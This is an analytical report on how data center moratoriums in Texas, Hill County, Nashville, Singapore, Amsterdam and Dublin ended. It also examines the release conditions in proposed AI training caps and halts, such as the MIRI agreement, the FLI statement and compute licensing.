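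The clean supply also has to be new. If a company signs a contract with an old hydroelectric dam, the dam's previous customers may get more of their power from gas, and total emissions may not fall. The signers of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge promised "new or otherwise additive" generation, as quoted by the American Public Power Association, but that wording covers gas plants as well as wind farms.

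The grid and emissions complaints conflict most directly over gas. If the 140-megawatt site ran on its own gas turbines all year, it would take almost no power from the grid, but it would emit about 490,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at a typical 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and its neighbors would breathe the other exhaust gases. Some operators describe their turbines as temporary, but Tom's Hardware expects them to run for years, because demand for AI computing is not temporary and alternatives such as small nuclear reactors may be a long way off. Backup generators raise a similar problem. Under the pledge, companies will make them available to the grid in emergencies, which may prevent a blackout, but most burn diesel.

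Under the renewable-power schedule in New York's Act, data centers could still be adding emissions more than a decade after the freeze ended.

### Why some conditions could take years to meet

There is a good case that grid conditions will delay construction well into the 2030s, whatever the companies promise. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company expected to produce 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 and aimed for 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). If output rises steadily along that path, GE Vernova will need until about the start of 2031 to clear its backlog, even if it takes no more orders.

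Other turbine makers are also booked years ahead. Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Mitsubishi Power's order books are full through 2030, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Argus, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, 2026). In June, however, another executive said it was booked out only until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were going quickly.

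Large transformers take another one to three years, and a site with turbines but no transformers still can't connect to the grid. These shortages slow construction even where there is no freeze. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the moment* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that a third to half of the US data centers planned for that year would probably be delayed or canceled, with the turbine shortage a leading cause.

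How much this would prolong a freeze depends on how the freeze is worded. If a state barred permits until enough new power plants were running to cover the summer peak, the wait could easily be five years or more. The freeze could end within months if developers only had to sign contracts for new supply and accept a tariff, even though the turbines would still be on order.

Rich companies can also shorten the wait. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery, and AI developers have more money than most turbine buyers. AI developers can also use smaller turbines, engines and batteries, or agree to cut their load at peak hours. Dry cooling doesn't need any of this equipment, so a water condition could be much quicker to satisfy than a grid condition, at least for a site that is still being designed.

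### A 140-megawatt site before and after

The following example shows how these fixes affect computing power. All its inputs are illustrative, and the site runs at full power all year.

The site has a 140-megawatt grid connection and a PUE of 1.4, so 100 megawatts (140 ÷ 1.4) reach the computers. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the computers use 876 million kilowatt-hours. At a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the site uses about 1.6 billion litres of water a year, roughly as much as 8,300 American homes use indoors. That WUE is at the top of the range that *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives for the largest class of data centers, which is 0.09 to 1.80. At 0.09, the site would use about 79 million litres a year.

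Now the owner installs sealed liquid cooling with dry coolers outside and buys new clean power to match its use each hour. On-site water use falls to nearly zero after the first fill, which takes no more water than the old system used in about eight hours. Emissions from power also fall to nearly zero. If the new cooling lowers PUE to 1.2, the same grid connection delivers about 117 megawatts to the computers (140 ÷ 1.2).

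| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 140 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Power reaching the computers | 100 megawatts | 117 megawatts |
| On-site water use per year | 1.6 billion litres | Near zero |
| Carbon dioxide from power per year, if gas supplied it before | 490,000 tonnes | Near zero |
| Largest 90-day training run | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

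The site that meets the environmental conditions has about 17 percent more computing power than the one that caused the complaints, once the owner adds chips to use it. But if dry cooling raised PUE to 1.5 instead, only 93 megawatts would reach the computers. Hot weather can also reduce the gain, because the grid connection limits the site's power in every hour. If PUE averaged 1.2 over the year but reached 1.3 on the hottest afternoons, the computers could draw only 108 megawatts at those times, unless batteries supplied the difference.

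The training figures assume that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server but not the cooling, so 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that, together they perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ per second. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under half the size of Grok 4's training run. With 117 megawatts, the site could finish the same run in 77 days. Even before the upgrade, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in one proposed treaty, in about ten hours.

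## How data center freezes have ended

The Texas pause on environmental permits for data centers lasted about eight weeks in the fall of 2026. The state had met its own condition for ending the pause according to one sentence of the governor's letter, but not another. Earlier freezes in Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin lasted longer, and governments there set new requirements for later data centers.

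### The Texas audit

In November 2025 Governor Abbott said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). By June 2026 he was telling regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. In July the chair of the state's power regulator, the Public Utility Commission, wrote back asking that the legislature give regulators more authority. Abbott ordered the audit on 3 August, three months before he was up for reelection.

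The job went to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. The Office of the Texas Governor listed what each project had to disclose: public subsidies, power use, water use, measures to protect neighbors, and ownership. The list includes details such as light controls and traffic improvements, but not what AI models the computers would train or run.

ERCOT (2026) told the Public Utility Commission on 20 August that it would carry out two reviews, the first to check whether large projects were real. Depending on the type of project, a developer might have to show that it controlled the land, had ordered equipment, signed contractors and put up financial security. ERCOT would also inspect some sites in person. Projects that failed or didn't respond would lose their place in Batch Zero, ERCOT's grid study for large new users. The second review was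 a questionnaire about community impacts. Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT published the questions on 18 September. Reports on both reviews were due on 10 December.

Neither review set a limit on water use, noise or emissions. A developer whose cooling system used a lot of water could pass the first review by providing its contracts and the second by describing the system accurately.

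While the checks went on, ERCOT stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more final approval to draw power from the grid. Seventeen projects were waiting only for that approval, and together they expected to reach a peak demand of about 6.6 gigawatts within five years. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts had to answer the questionnaire but could go on connecting. In April ERCOT had counted 157 planned sites of that size, totaling almost 8.8 gigawatts, more than the seventeen waiting projects combined.

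The release condition for the grid pause was the completion of the eligibility check, but many projects would then have to wait for the Batch Zero study. ERCOT had planned to deliver the study's results by 9 April 2027. According to Utility Dive, an ERCOT official said in August that it would miss that date and was still working out a new one.

### What the September letter required

The August pause did little to stop data centers that generate all their own power, because they don't need permission to draw power from the grid. Abbott closed much of this gap on 21 September, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers. The commission handles the air pollution permits that on-site gas plants need and stormwater permits for construction sites.

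Abbott's letter described the release condition in more than one way. In the passage that Cobler quotes, data centers had to "pay their own way, protect our grid and water" and complete two audits, one by ERCOT and one by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. Taken literally, that standard was too demanding for anyone to show by November that every proposed data center met it. But in another sentence, quoted by Baddour (2026) in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, Abbott told state agencies to hold back approvals only "until this information is acquired", a condition that ERCOT could satisfy without writing a report.

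Abbott also wrote in the letter that the environmental commission had to wait because it would need to consider the audit's information when deciding on later permits. This reason fits better with waiting for the finished reports, although the commission could perhaps have worked from the developers' raw answers.

### Permits during the pause

The pause leaked almost at once. FracTracker, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, went through public records with the advocacy group Public Citizen and found 35 permitting actions for data center projects in the weeks after the letter. Baddour breaks them down:

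- The commission fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them.
- It approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects.
- It certified emissions estimates for seven.
- It issued public notices for three.

Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approving permits, not processing them, and that the commission had approved none. That is a fair answer for most of the list, because assigning an engineer to an application is ordinary office work, and doing it during a pause mainly lets the permit come out sooner afterwards. The answer is harder to reconcile with the 11 stormwater approvals, which builders need before they can start moving earth.

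The commission seems to have eventually accepted the point. It said it had suspended the permits, then shut down its whole automated filing system and made applicants send paper forms for staff to review, according to The Gilmer Mirror. This suggests that software had been granting routine approvals without anyone checking whether the applicant was building a data center. New York's order avoids this problem by exempting routine approvals, but this lets some projects through.

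### The restart

On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. Two days later ERCOT told the Public Utility Commission that 433 of 465 projects, or 93 percent, had answered the questionnaire, and that this was enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis" in the final report. On 13 November Abbott's office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the environmental commission resumed its normal reviews.

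Michael Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, counted 2.9 gigawatts of new on-site gas plants for data centers approved within a few days, after almost two months with none. Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects and checks Texas's air permit database every day. One permit lets SpaceX run 35 mobile turbines, with about 750 megawatts of capacity, at a new campus near Brownsville, and later replace them with eight permanent ones. Satellite images suggest that SpaceX had started installing the mobile turbines before it had the permit.

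An H100 chip needs about 1,600 watts, including cooling, so 2.9 gigawatts could power about 1.8 million of them. If they all worked on one model, they could match the computation of Grok 4's training run in about eight days. The actual number of chips would be lower because on-site plants usually include spare generators.

But developers need more than a permit. Thomas puts the capacity of permitted on-site gas plants in Texas at 24 gigawatts. Only about 3 gigawatts of that is operating or under construction, and the rest is waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead. An eight-week pause on new permits made no difference to most of that capacity, because the projects already had their permits.

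### Was the condition met?

There is a reasonable case that it was. The letter said "acquired", and by mid-November ERCOT had acquired nearly all the information it was likely to get. The timing also predated the election, since ERCOT's August timetable already had information gathering ending in October or November and the reports following on 10 December. The restart didn't guarantee anyone a permit, because the commission said it would evaluate each application under the usual state and federal laws.

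However, the audit was supposed to cover every data center trying to connect to the grid, and 32 projects had not answered. The developers with the worst plans for water or noise may have had the most reason not to. A 93 percent response rate is therefore less impressive for an audit than for a survey meant to describe a typical project, where it would be excellent. The notice also concerned only ERCOT's questionnaire, although the letter had asked for the water board's audit too.

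Abbott's office lifted the pause ten days after he lost the election, 27 days before ERCOT's findings were due and about two months before a successor who had promised a longer freeze would take over. In *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), Public Citizen, which had helped expose the October permits, called the restart a rush by an outgoing administration and complained that the commission hadn't told the public about it. Public Citizen also objected that the commission hadn't explained how it would use ERCOT's findings in its decisions. A FracTracker researcher called the whole affair "political theatre".

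The two explanations are compatible. The letter's text gave Abbott some support for either ending the pause in mid-November or waiting for the reports in December. The condition was probably met on its weakest reading, and Abbott's decision to use that reading was political. No one knows whether Abbott would have waited after winning. The pause had started six weeks before the vote, when being tough on data centers was popular in both parties, so it would be odd to treat only its end as political.

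People outside the government may find the audit hard to judge even after it is finished. ERCOT wanted to publish what projects had told it about water, electricity and noise, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 had agreed (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). ERCOT also planned that only a confidential version of its report would name the projects that hadn't replied. A town may get only a statewide average, which wouldn't show whether a nearby data center will drain its wells.

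AI safety had no role in the argument over the restart either, which was about secrecy, water and air.

### A second Texas freeze

Hinojosa has promised to pause data center approvals again after taking office on 19 January 2027. The Texas Tribune's story in The Gilmer Mirror says the pause would last until legislators pass new state laws, but KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) says it would last until the legislature meets in January. The second version can't be quite right, because the legislature convenes on 12 January, a week before Hinojosa becomes governor and the pause could begin.

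If a freeze ends only when a new law passes, its length depends heavily on when the legislature meets. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every two years, for up to 140 days, and this one has to finish by 31 May. If it passes nothing, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, drop the freeze or keep it in place until 2029. Opponents of data centers might prefer no law if that prolonged the freeze. Hinojosa's agenda includes more say for local communities, union labor requirements and an end to tax subsidies for data centers, but none of these items concerns AI safety.

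Developers have reason to hurry. Thomas found 38 on-site gas plants with permits pending and estimated that the state could approve 6 to 10 gigawatts of that capacity before Abbott leaves. In Shackelford County, a campus for OpenAI has a permit for 709 megawatts of gas engines, less than half of what it needs, and a second permit for 2.6 gigawatts looks likely to arrive in time. South of Dallas, a campus for Anthropic has a permit for about 490 megawatts of a planned 1.6 gigawatts, and Thomas thinks its second permit is in much more doubt. A freeze in January could therefore hold back one company but not the other because of when their power suppliers applied for permits, regardless of how safe their models are.

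### Hill County and Nashville

Hill County, south of Fort Worth, adopted a moratorium of up to one year in May 2026, apparently the first by a Texas county, and rescinded it on 4 June. RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres there, had sued for $100 million on 27 May. It argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers" and that the pause endangered its place in the grid connection queue because it had state deadlines to meet (Goldenstein 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

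The county was in a weak position because Texas counties, unlike cities, generally can't use zoning to decide what gets built where. Almost half of the data centers planned in Texas are outside city limits. The commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist of requirements, which the county says rests on existing state laws. RCM Hill later dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

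The prospect of a ruinous judgment ended this freeze after only a few weeks, though it was written to last up to a year. Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, still considered it a success because some of the less honest developers had left and officials had gained time to write the checklist. That seems fair, since a freeze that ends early can still change what gets built if somebody uses the time. But the checklist was for local officials to give to developers, and AI safety played no part in the freeze, the lawsuit or the settlement.

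Courts may end other freezes in a similar way. WilmerHale describes a suit in Chatham County, North Carolina, where a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed in writing that the zoning allowed it. If the court agrees that this gave the developer a vested right, which is permission that a later rule can't take away, the project could go ahead during the moratorium. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency freeze requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition isn't one. At a hearing in July, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was preventing.

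Nashville's freeze expired on 1 December 2026, with new zoning rules in place for future data centers. WilmerHale says that many moratoriums end this way, with local governments letting them lapse or repealing them once they have permanent standards on matters such as noise, water and distance from neighboring homes. It advises developers that the pause may matter less than the rules written during it. This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping that a freeze will slow AI, because the rules govern how developers build, not whether they build. Zoning covers land and buildings, and Nashville's freeze ended without any test of the AI that those buildings might hold.

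### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It is a small, hot island with little room for wind or solar farms, and by 2020 data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity. The government imposed the freeze through its control over land and approvals and published no end date, so the formal release condition was little more than an official decision that growth could resume sustainably.

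Singapore reopened to new data centers in 2022, when the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Economic Development Board invited companies to compete for about 60 megawatts of capacity. To qualify, a data center had to achieve a PUE of 1.3 or lower and earn the top grade in the country's green building scheme. The agencies also considered how each proposal would benefit Singapore's economy and international connections. In July 2023 they chose Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, and awarded them about 80 megawatts in total. A 2024 government plan made room for at least 300 megawatts more, and a second competition opened in December 2025 for at least 200 megawatts.

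Singapore is unusual because it replaced its freeze with rationing of new capacity, so a developer who meets the efficiency standard still may not get any. Within Singapore, this limits computing power more firmly than a typical American freeze does, but developers responded partly by building across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The criteria for allocating capacity reward efficient cooling and economic value, and a company planning to train a dangerous model could score well on both.

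Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer froze new data centers in July 2019 because they were running short of land and grid capacity. They used a preparatory decision, a Dutch planning tool that stops development while a municipality writes new rules. It lapses after a year unless the municipality has published a draft plan, which gave officials a strong reason to finish. In 2020 Amsterdam adopted a policy that confined data centers to certain districts, required a PUE of 1.2 and planned for up to 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) of growth by 2030. New data centers also had to offer their waste heat for warming homes.

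Amsterdam lifted its first freeze as planned, once it had written a data center policy. But the power shortage returned, and in 2025 the city stopped accepting new data centers again. Its rules had made each data center more efficient and better located, but hadn't created enough grid capacity for all of them. Neither freeze addressed AI safety.

Dublin had a near-freeze on new data centers without a formal moratorium. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each new data center by its location, its ability to generate or store its own power, and its willingness to cut demand when supplies were tight. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that Dublin was unlikely to get new data center connections until about 2028. The release condition was physical, because the near-freeze would last until the grid had room. Data centers already used a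 large and growing share of Ireland's electricity, and that share reached 22 percent in 2024.

In December 2025 the regulator published a new connection policy. A new data center must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby. After a transition period of up to six years, it must also get at least 80 percent of its electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland. Dublin's restrictions therefore eased earlier than expected because the regulator changed what developers had to provide, while grid capacity in the capital was still limited. A developer that can afford turbines and wind farms can now apply, and the regulator doesn't ask what it plans to compute.

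### Comparing the six cases

| Place | Release condition on paper | What ended the freeze | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, environmental permits | Completed audits, or information "acquired" | A notice from the governor's office | 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants approved within days |
| Hill County | One year at most | A lawsuit | A checklist for developers |
| Nashville | An end date | The date arrived | New zoning rules |
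| Singapore | No published date or test | A decision to reopen by competition | About 80 megawatts awarded in the first round |
| Amsterdam | One year, to write a policy | The new policy | Up to 670 megavolt-amperes planned by 2030, then a new stop in 2025 |
| Dublin | Room on the grid, in effect | New connection rules | Applicants must bring their own power supply |

AI safety played no part in ending any of these freezes, but this doesn't show that governments would ignore a safety condition if they had written one. None of the freezes had a safety condition, so officials never had to decide whether one had been met. The freezes in Singapore and Amsterdam also began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone connected data centers with catastrophic risks from AI.

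Six cases are too few to support a general rate. Even if these freezes had been drawn at random from a large group, finding none in which safety mattered would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with safety mattering in up to 39 percent of the group (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The six are also far from a random sample. They are well-known cases, and most were chosen because the freeze had ended, which leaves out places where a freeze has quietly gone on for years.

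The freezes also differ too much to average. Hill County's lasted a few weeks and Singapore's about three years. A single developer in effect struck down one freeze, while a national energy policy replaced another. The capacity figures aren't comparable either, because the Texas figure is for gas plants and the Singapore figure is for data centers.

A few cases are enough to show that a freeze can end before the original problem goes away. Texas restarted permits before anyone had published the findings, and Hill County gave up its freeze without solving any of the problems that prompted it. In Dublin, regulators changed the terms before the grid had caught up.

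The cases also suggest, more tentatively, that money and legal authority matter as much as wording. Amsterdam had a planning power designed for temporary freezes, and its freeze lasted until the city had a policy. Hill County was relying on a power it probably didn't have, so a better release condition would not have saved its freeze. In Texas, the governor had the power to keep waiting but had two months left in office.

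## Compute caps and treaties that end on safety grounds

Freezes like those in Texas and New York stop permits and construction. Other proposals would limit AI training directly, through a training-compute cap or an international halt, and their supporters want the limits to stay until developers can build more capable AI without catastrophe. These are still proposals, so their wording is the main evidence of how they would end. Most define what would stop much more precisely than what would allow it to resume.

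### The six-month pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to last at least six months, so if every lab had stopped that day, any of them could have resumed on 22 September.

The signers wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. They also wrote that powerful AI should be developed only once people were confident that its risks would be manageable. They didn't tie the end of the pause to this safety condition, so a lab could have resumed training in the seventh month with the protocols unfinished.

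No major lab paused. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a much stricter proposal. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI.

### What the MIRI agreement would limit

That stricter proposal came from MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They want the halt to be international because they think that if the United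 States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

The agreement has three limits on training:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may do post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

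These limits are low by current standards. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They capped training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that limit to be safe with current training methods, and even if those methods improve somewhat.

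To enforce the limits, each country would have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. At roughly 1,600 watts each, they draw about 26 kilowatts, so the agreement would cover sites that draw about 2,000 times less power than the 50-megawatt sites in New York's order.

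### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would propose new limits, and either country could veto them. The body's head could change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Amendments to the agreement itself would need the consent of every council member. A conference would review the agreement every three years.

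A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to disable or give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it withdrew, the remaining members could still take action against it, including military action as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power more widely by letting a council of 15 countries change the limits by majority vote. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have been enough. The draft was published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book about superintelligence.

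The two-country veto makes the limits harder to raise, as the drafters presumably intended, but it also makes them harder to lower, and they may need lowering. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. In a little under six years at that rate, a 10²⁴ run would produce a model as capable as Grok 4. To hold abilities where they are, the council would have to cut the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² within four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴).

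As training methods improve, a fixed cap allows more capable AI without anyone deciding that it is safe. The agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods. If the restrictions worked poorly, either country could keep the cap too high by refusing to lower it.

### No stated test for lifting the ban

The drafters intend the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed an agreement that could last for decades.

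The explanatory part of the report lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The drafters say the exact details remain open to debate.

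None of this is in the binding rules on training, amendments or duration, and MIRI goes through all fifteen articles without mentioning a test for lifting the ban. The agreement has unlimited duration. The technical body may test new models and revise the limits based on the results, but the article on testing doesn't specify which results would justify which limit.

Solving alignment would not end the ban automatically. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would presumably have this capability too, though it would never use it. Building one would therefore remain illegal until the United States and China amended the agreement, even if every expert thought it was safe.

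An appendix describes six stages that countries might go through. In the fifth, the world works on the problems blocking safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it uses the solutions to build superintelligence. The appendix gives no test for when the fifth stage is complete.

### Does the agreement have an exit plan?

*AI 2040* is a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China slow AI development together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan pauses development in the mid-2030s at the level where AI outperforms top human experts, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about it. The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15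 percent chance of total catastrophe.

Supporters of Plan A have objected that the MIRI agreement has no exit plan. The agreement's defenders reply that it creates a body that can change the rules, which is an exit. That body can judge safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough) once developers produce credible ones. The defenders think more specific exit conditions would be guesswork today and that better-informed people should decide later.

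A stronger version of the critics' objection is that if the governing body starts approving new AI based on safety cases, the world returns to something like Plan A, but with less research to draw on. The MIRI agreement restricts much AI research and limits most experiments to small new models and old large ones. Plan A's supporters would rather do alignment research on the most capable models that people can control. One of them also reports that long halts often break down in wargames. If a real halt broke down too, the conditions for ending it might never matter.

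Defenders answer that safety researchers could ask for more computing power, and the agreement does allow exceptions for safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. How well this would work depends on how readily officials granted the exceptions, and either country could veto any of them.

The agreement has a legal way out, as its defenders say, but whether anyone would be ready to use it depends largely on whether alignment research needs very capable models. If it does, the agreement could delay the results that would justify ending it. If theory and work on existing models are enough, the cap does little to hold the research back. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in AI so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. That is a good reason not to experiment on such systems, but it also means that success with weaker models would be limited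 evidence about stronger ones.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how national regulators would bind companies but gives no procedure for the two countries to settle what the regulators should prohibit. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a more sympathetic essay, describes the plan as a way for both countries to take the time they need to become confident in their systems' safety. But they could reach different conclusions from the same research, and one might want to resume while the other didn't.

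### Scientific consensus, public support and justified confidence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the statement sets no end date. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

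Both conditions have to hold, so public opposition could keep the ban in place even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Only the scientific condition is about safety, since people might withhold their consent because of jobs or religion. Under the statement, the two conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, so a government could keep it after both were met.

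The wording doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who counts them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Few people would call that a consensus on safety, but if the figure fell to 15 percent, a government that wanted to resume could plausibly claim one. A law based on the statement would need to set a threshold and specify whether researchers at AI companies are counted.

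Two of the MIRI agreement's drafters had proposed a different standard earlier in 2025. They recommended that countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, then halt it until there was "justified confidence" that it could continue safely.

This standard could give a different answer from the consensus test. If nearly all researchers came to believe that superintelligence was safe because a few impressive models had behaved well, their consensus might not be justified. Confidence might also be justified before there was any consensus, if a small team found a sound method that few others had checked. Justified confidence is closer to what matters, but it is harder to measure than consensus, because a survey can count opinions without showing whether they are well founded.

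### The Compute Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on how to physically enforce a halt. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a set of controls on chips, chip sales and data centers that would temporarily stop training above a compute limit. They give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of the limits regulators often propose.

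One of these controls is offline licensing. Each license allows a chip a fixed number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows sharply unless an authority renews the license. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a license for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 29 days. A thousand such chips working together could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP before needing renewals, so the authority would also have to check for training runs spread over many chips.

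If nobody acts, building resumes when a freeze reaches its end date, but licensed chips stop computing when their licenses run out. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the authority could base license renewals on current risk levels or on compliance with safety protocols.

The paper calls the pause temporary, but its discussion of thresholds includes no test for ending it. It proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit, aided by tests of what models can do. If a new model matched the previous best with less computation, the panel could adjust the limit to account for better training methods. That is a reason to lower the limit, and the paper gives no corresponding rule for raising it.

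They also reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of. This worry is reasonable, and it applies at least as strongly to ending a pause. A regulator who lifted a pause because of clean test results would be assuming that the tests covered everything important.

### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with tentative proposals for domestic rules.

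Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of such rules, lists the project's four options:

- A company temporarily stops improving its most capable models and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- A company reserves minimum shares of its computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.
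- A company may use only older models for AI research, such as those from nine months earlier.
- A company may not create more than a set amount of existential risk, such as 1 percent per month, as judged by third-party assessors.

The last option is a standard with no end date. A company with an assessed risk of 0.3 percent a month could carry on as before. If the figure rose to 2 percent, the company would have to slow down or make its systems safer until the assessors were satisfied. Unlike a construction freeze, which is over once it has been lifted, the rule would apply again whenever the risk rose.

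A company that stayed exactly at the one percent monthly ceiling for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²). If three companies did so, and their risks were independent, the total would be about 30 percent (1 − 0.99³⁶), three times the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. A lower ceiling or a single yearly limit for the whole industry would keep the total down, though companies would then have to divide the allowance among themselves.

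A more serious difficulty is that enforcing the ceiling requires a regulator to measure the risk itself, while enforcing the first three options requires it to see how a company uses its chips and models. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a monthly rate, so one assessor might estimate 0.2 percent and another 4 percent, and a month without a catastrophe would do little to show who was right. Companies face a similar problem when their safety frameworks commit them to stop at a dangerous level of capability.

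*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build human-level AI, recommends that the team estimating the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint be separate from the people managing the risks. This separation would reduce the temptation to choose a convenient estimate, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

### Sorting the proposals

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end or loosen it | Kind of release condition |
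|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Date |
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The United States and China agree to a change | Official decision |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Standard, with no measure |
| Earlier halt by two MIRI drafters | The most advanced AI development | "Justified confidence" in safety | Standard, with no measure |
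| Compute Pause Button | Training above a chosen limit | Regulators revise the limit with expert advice | Official decision |
| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | Development at companies above the ceiling | Assessors put the risk at 1 percent a month or less | Standard, with a number |

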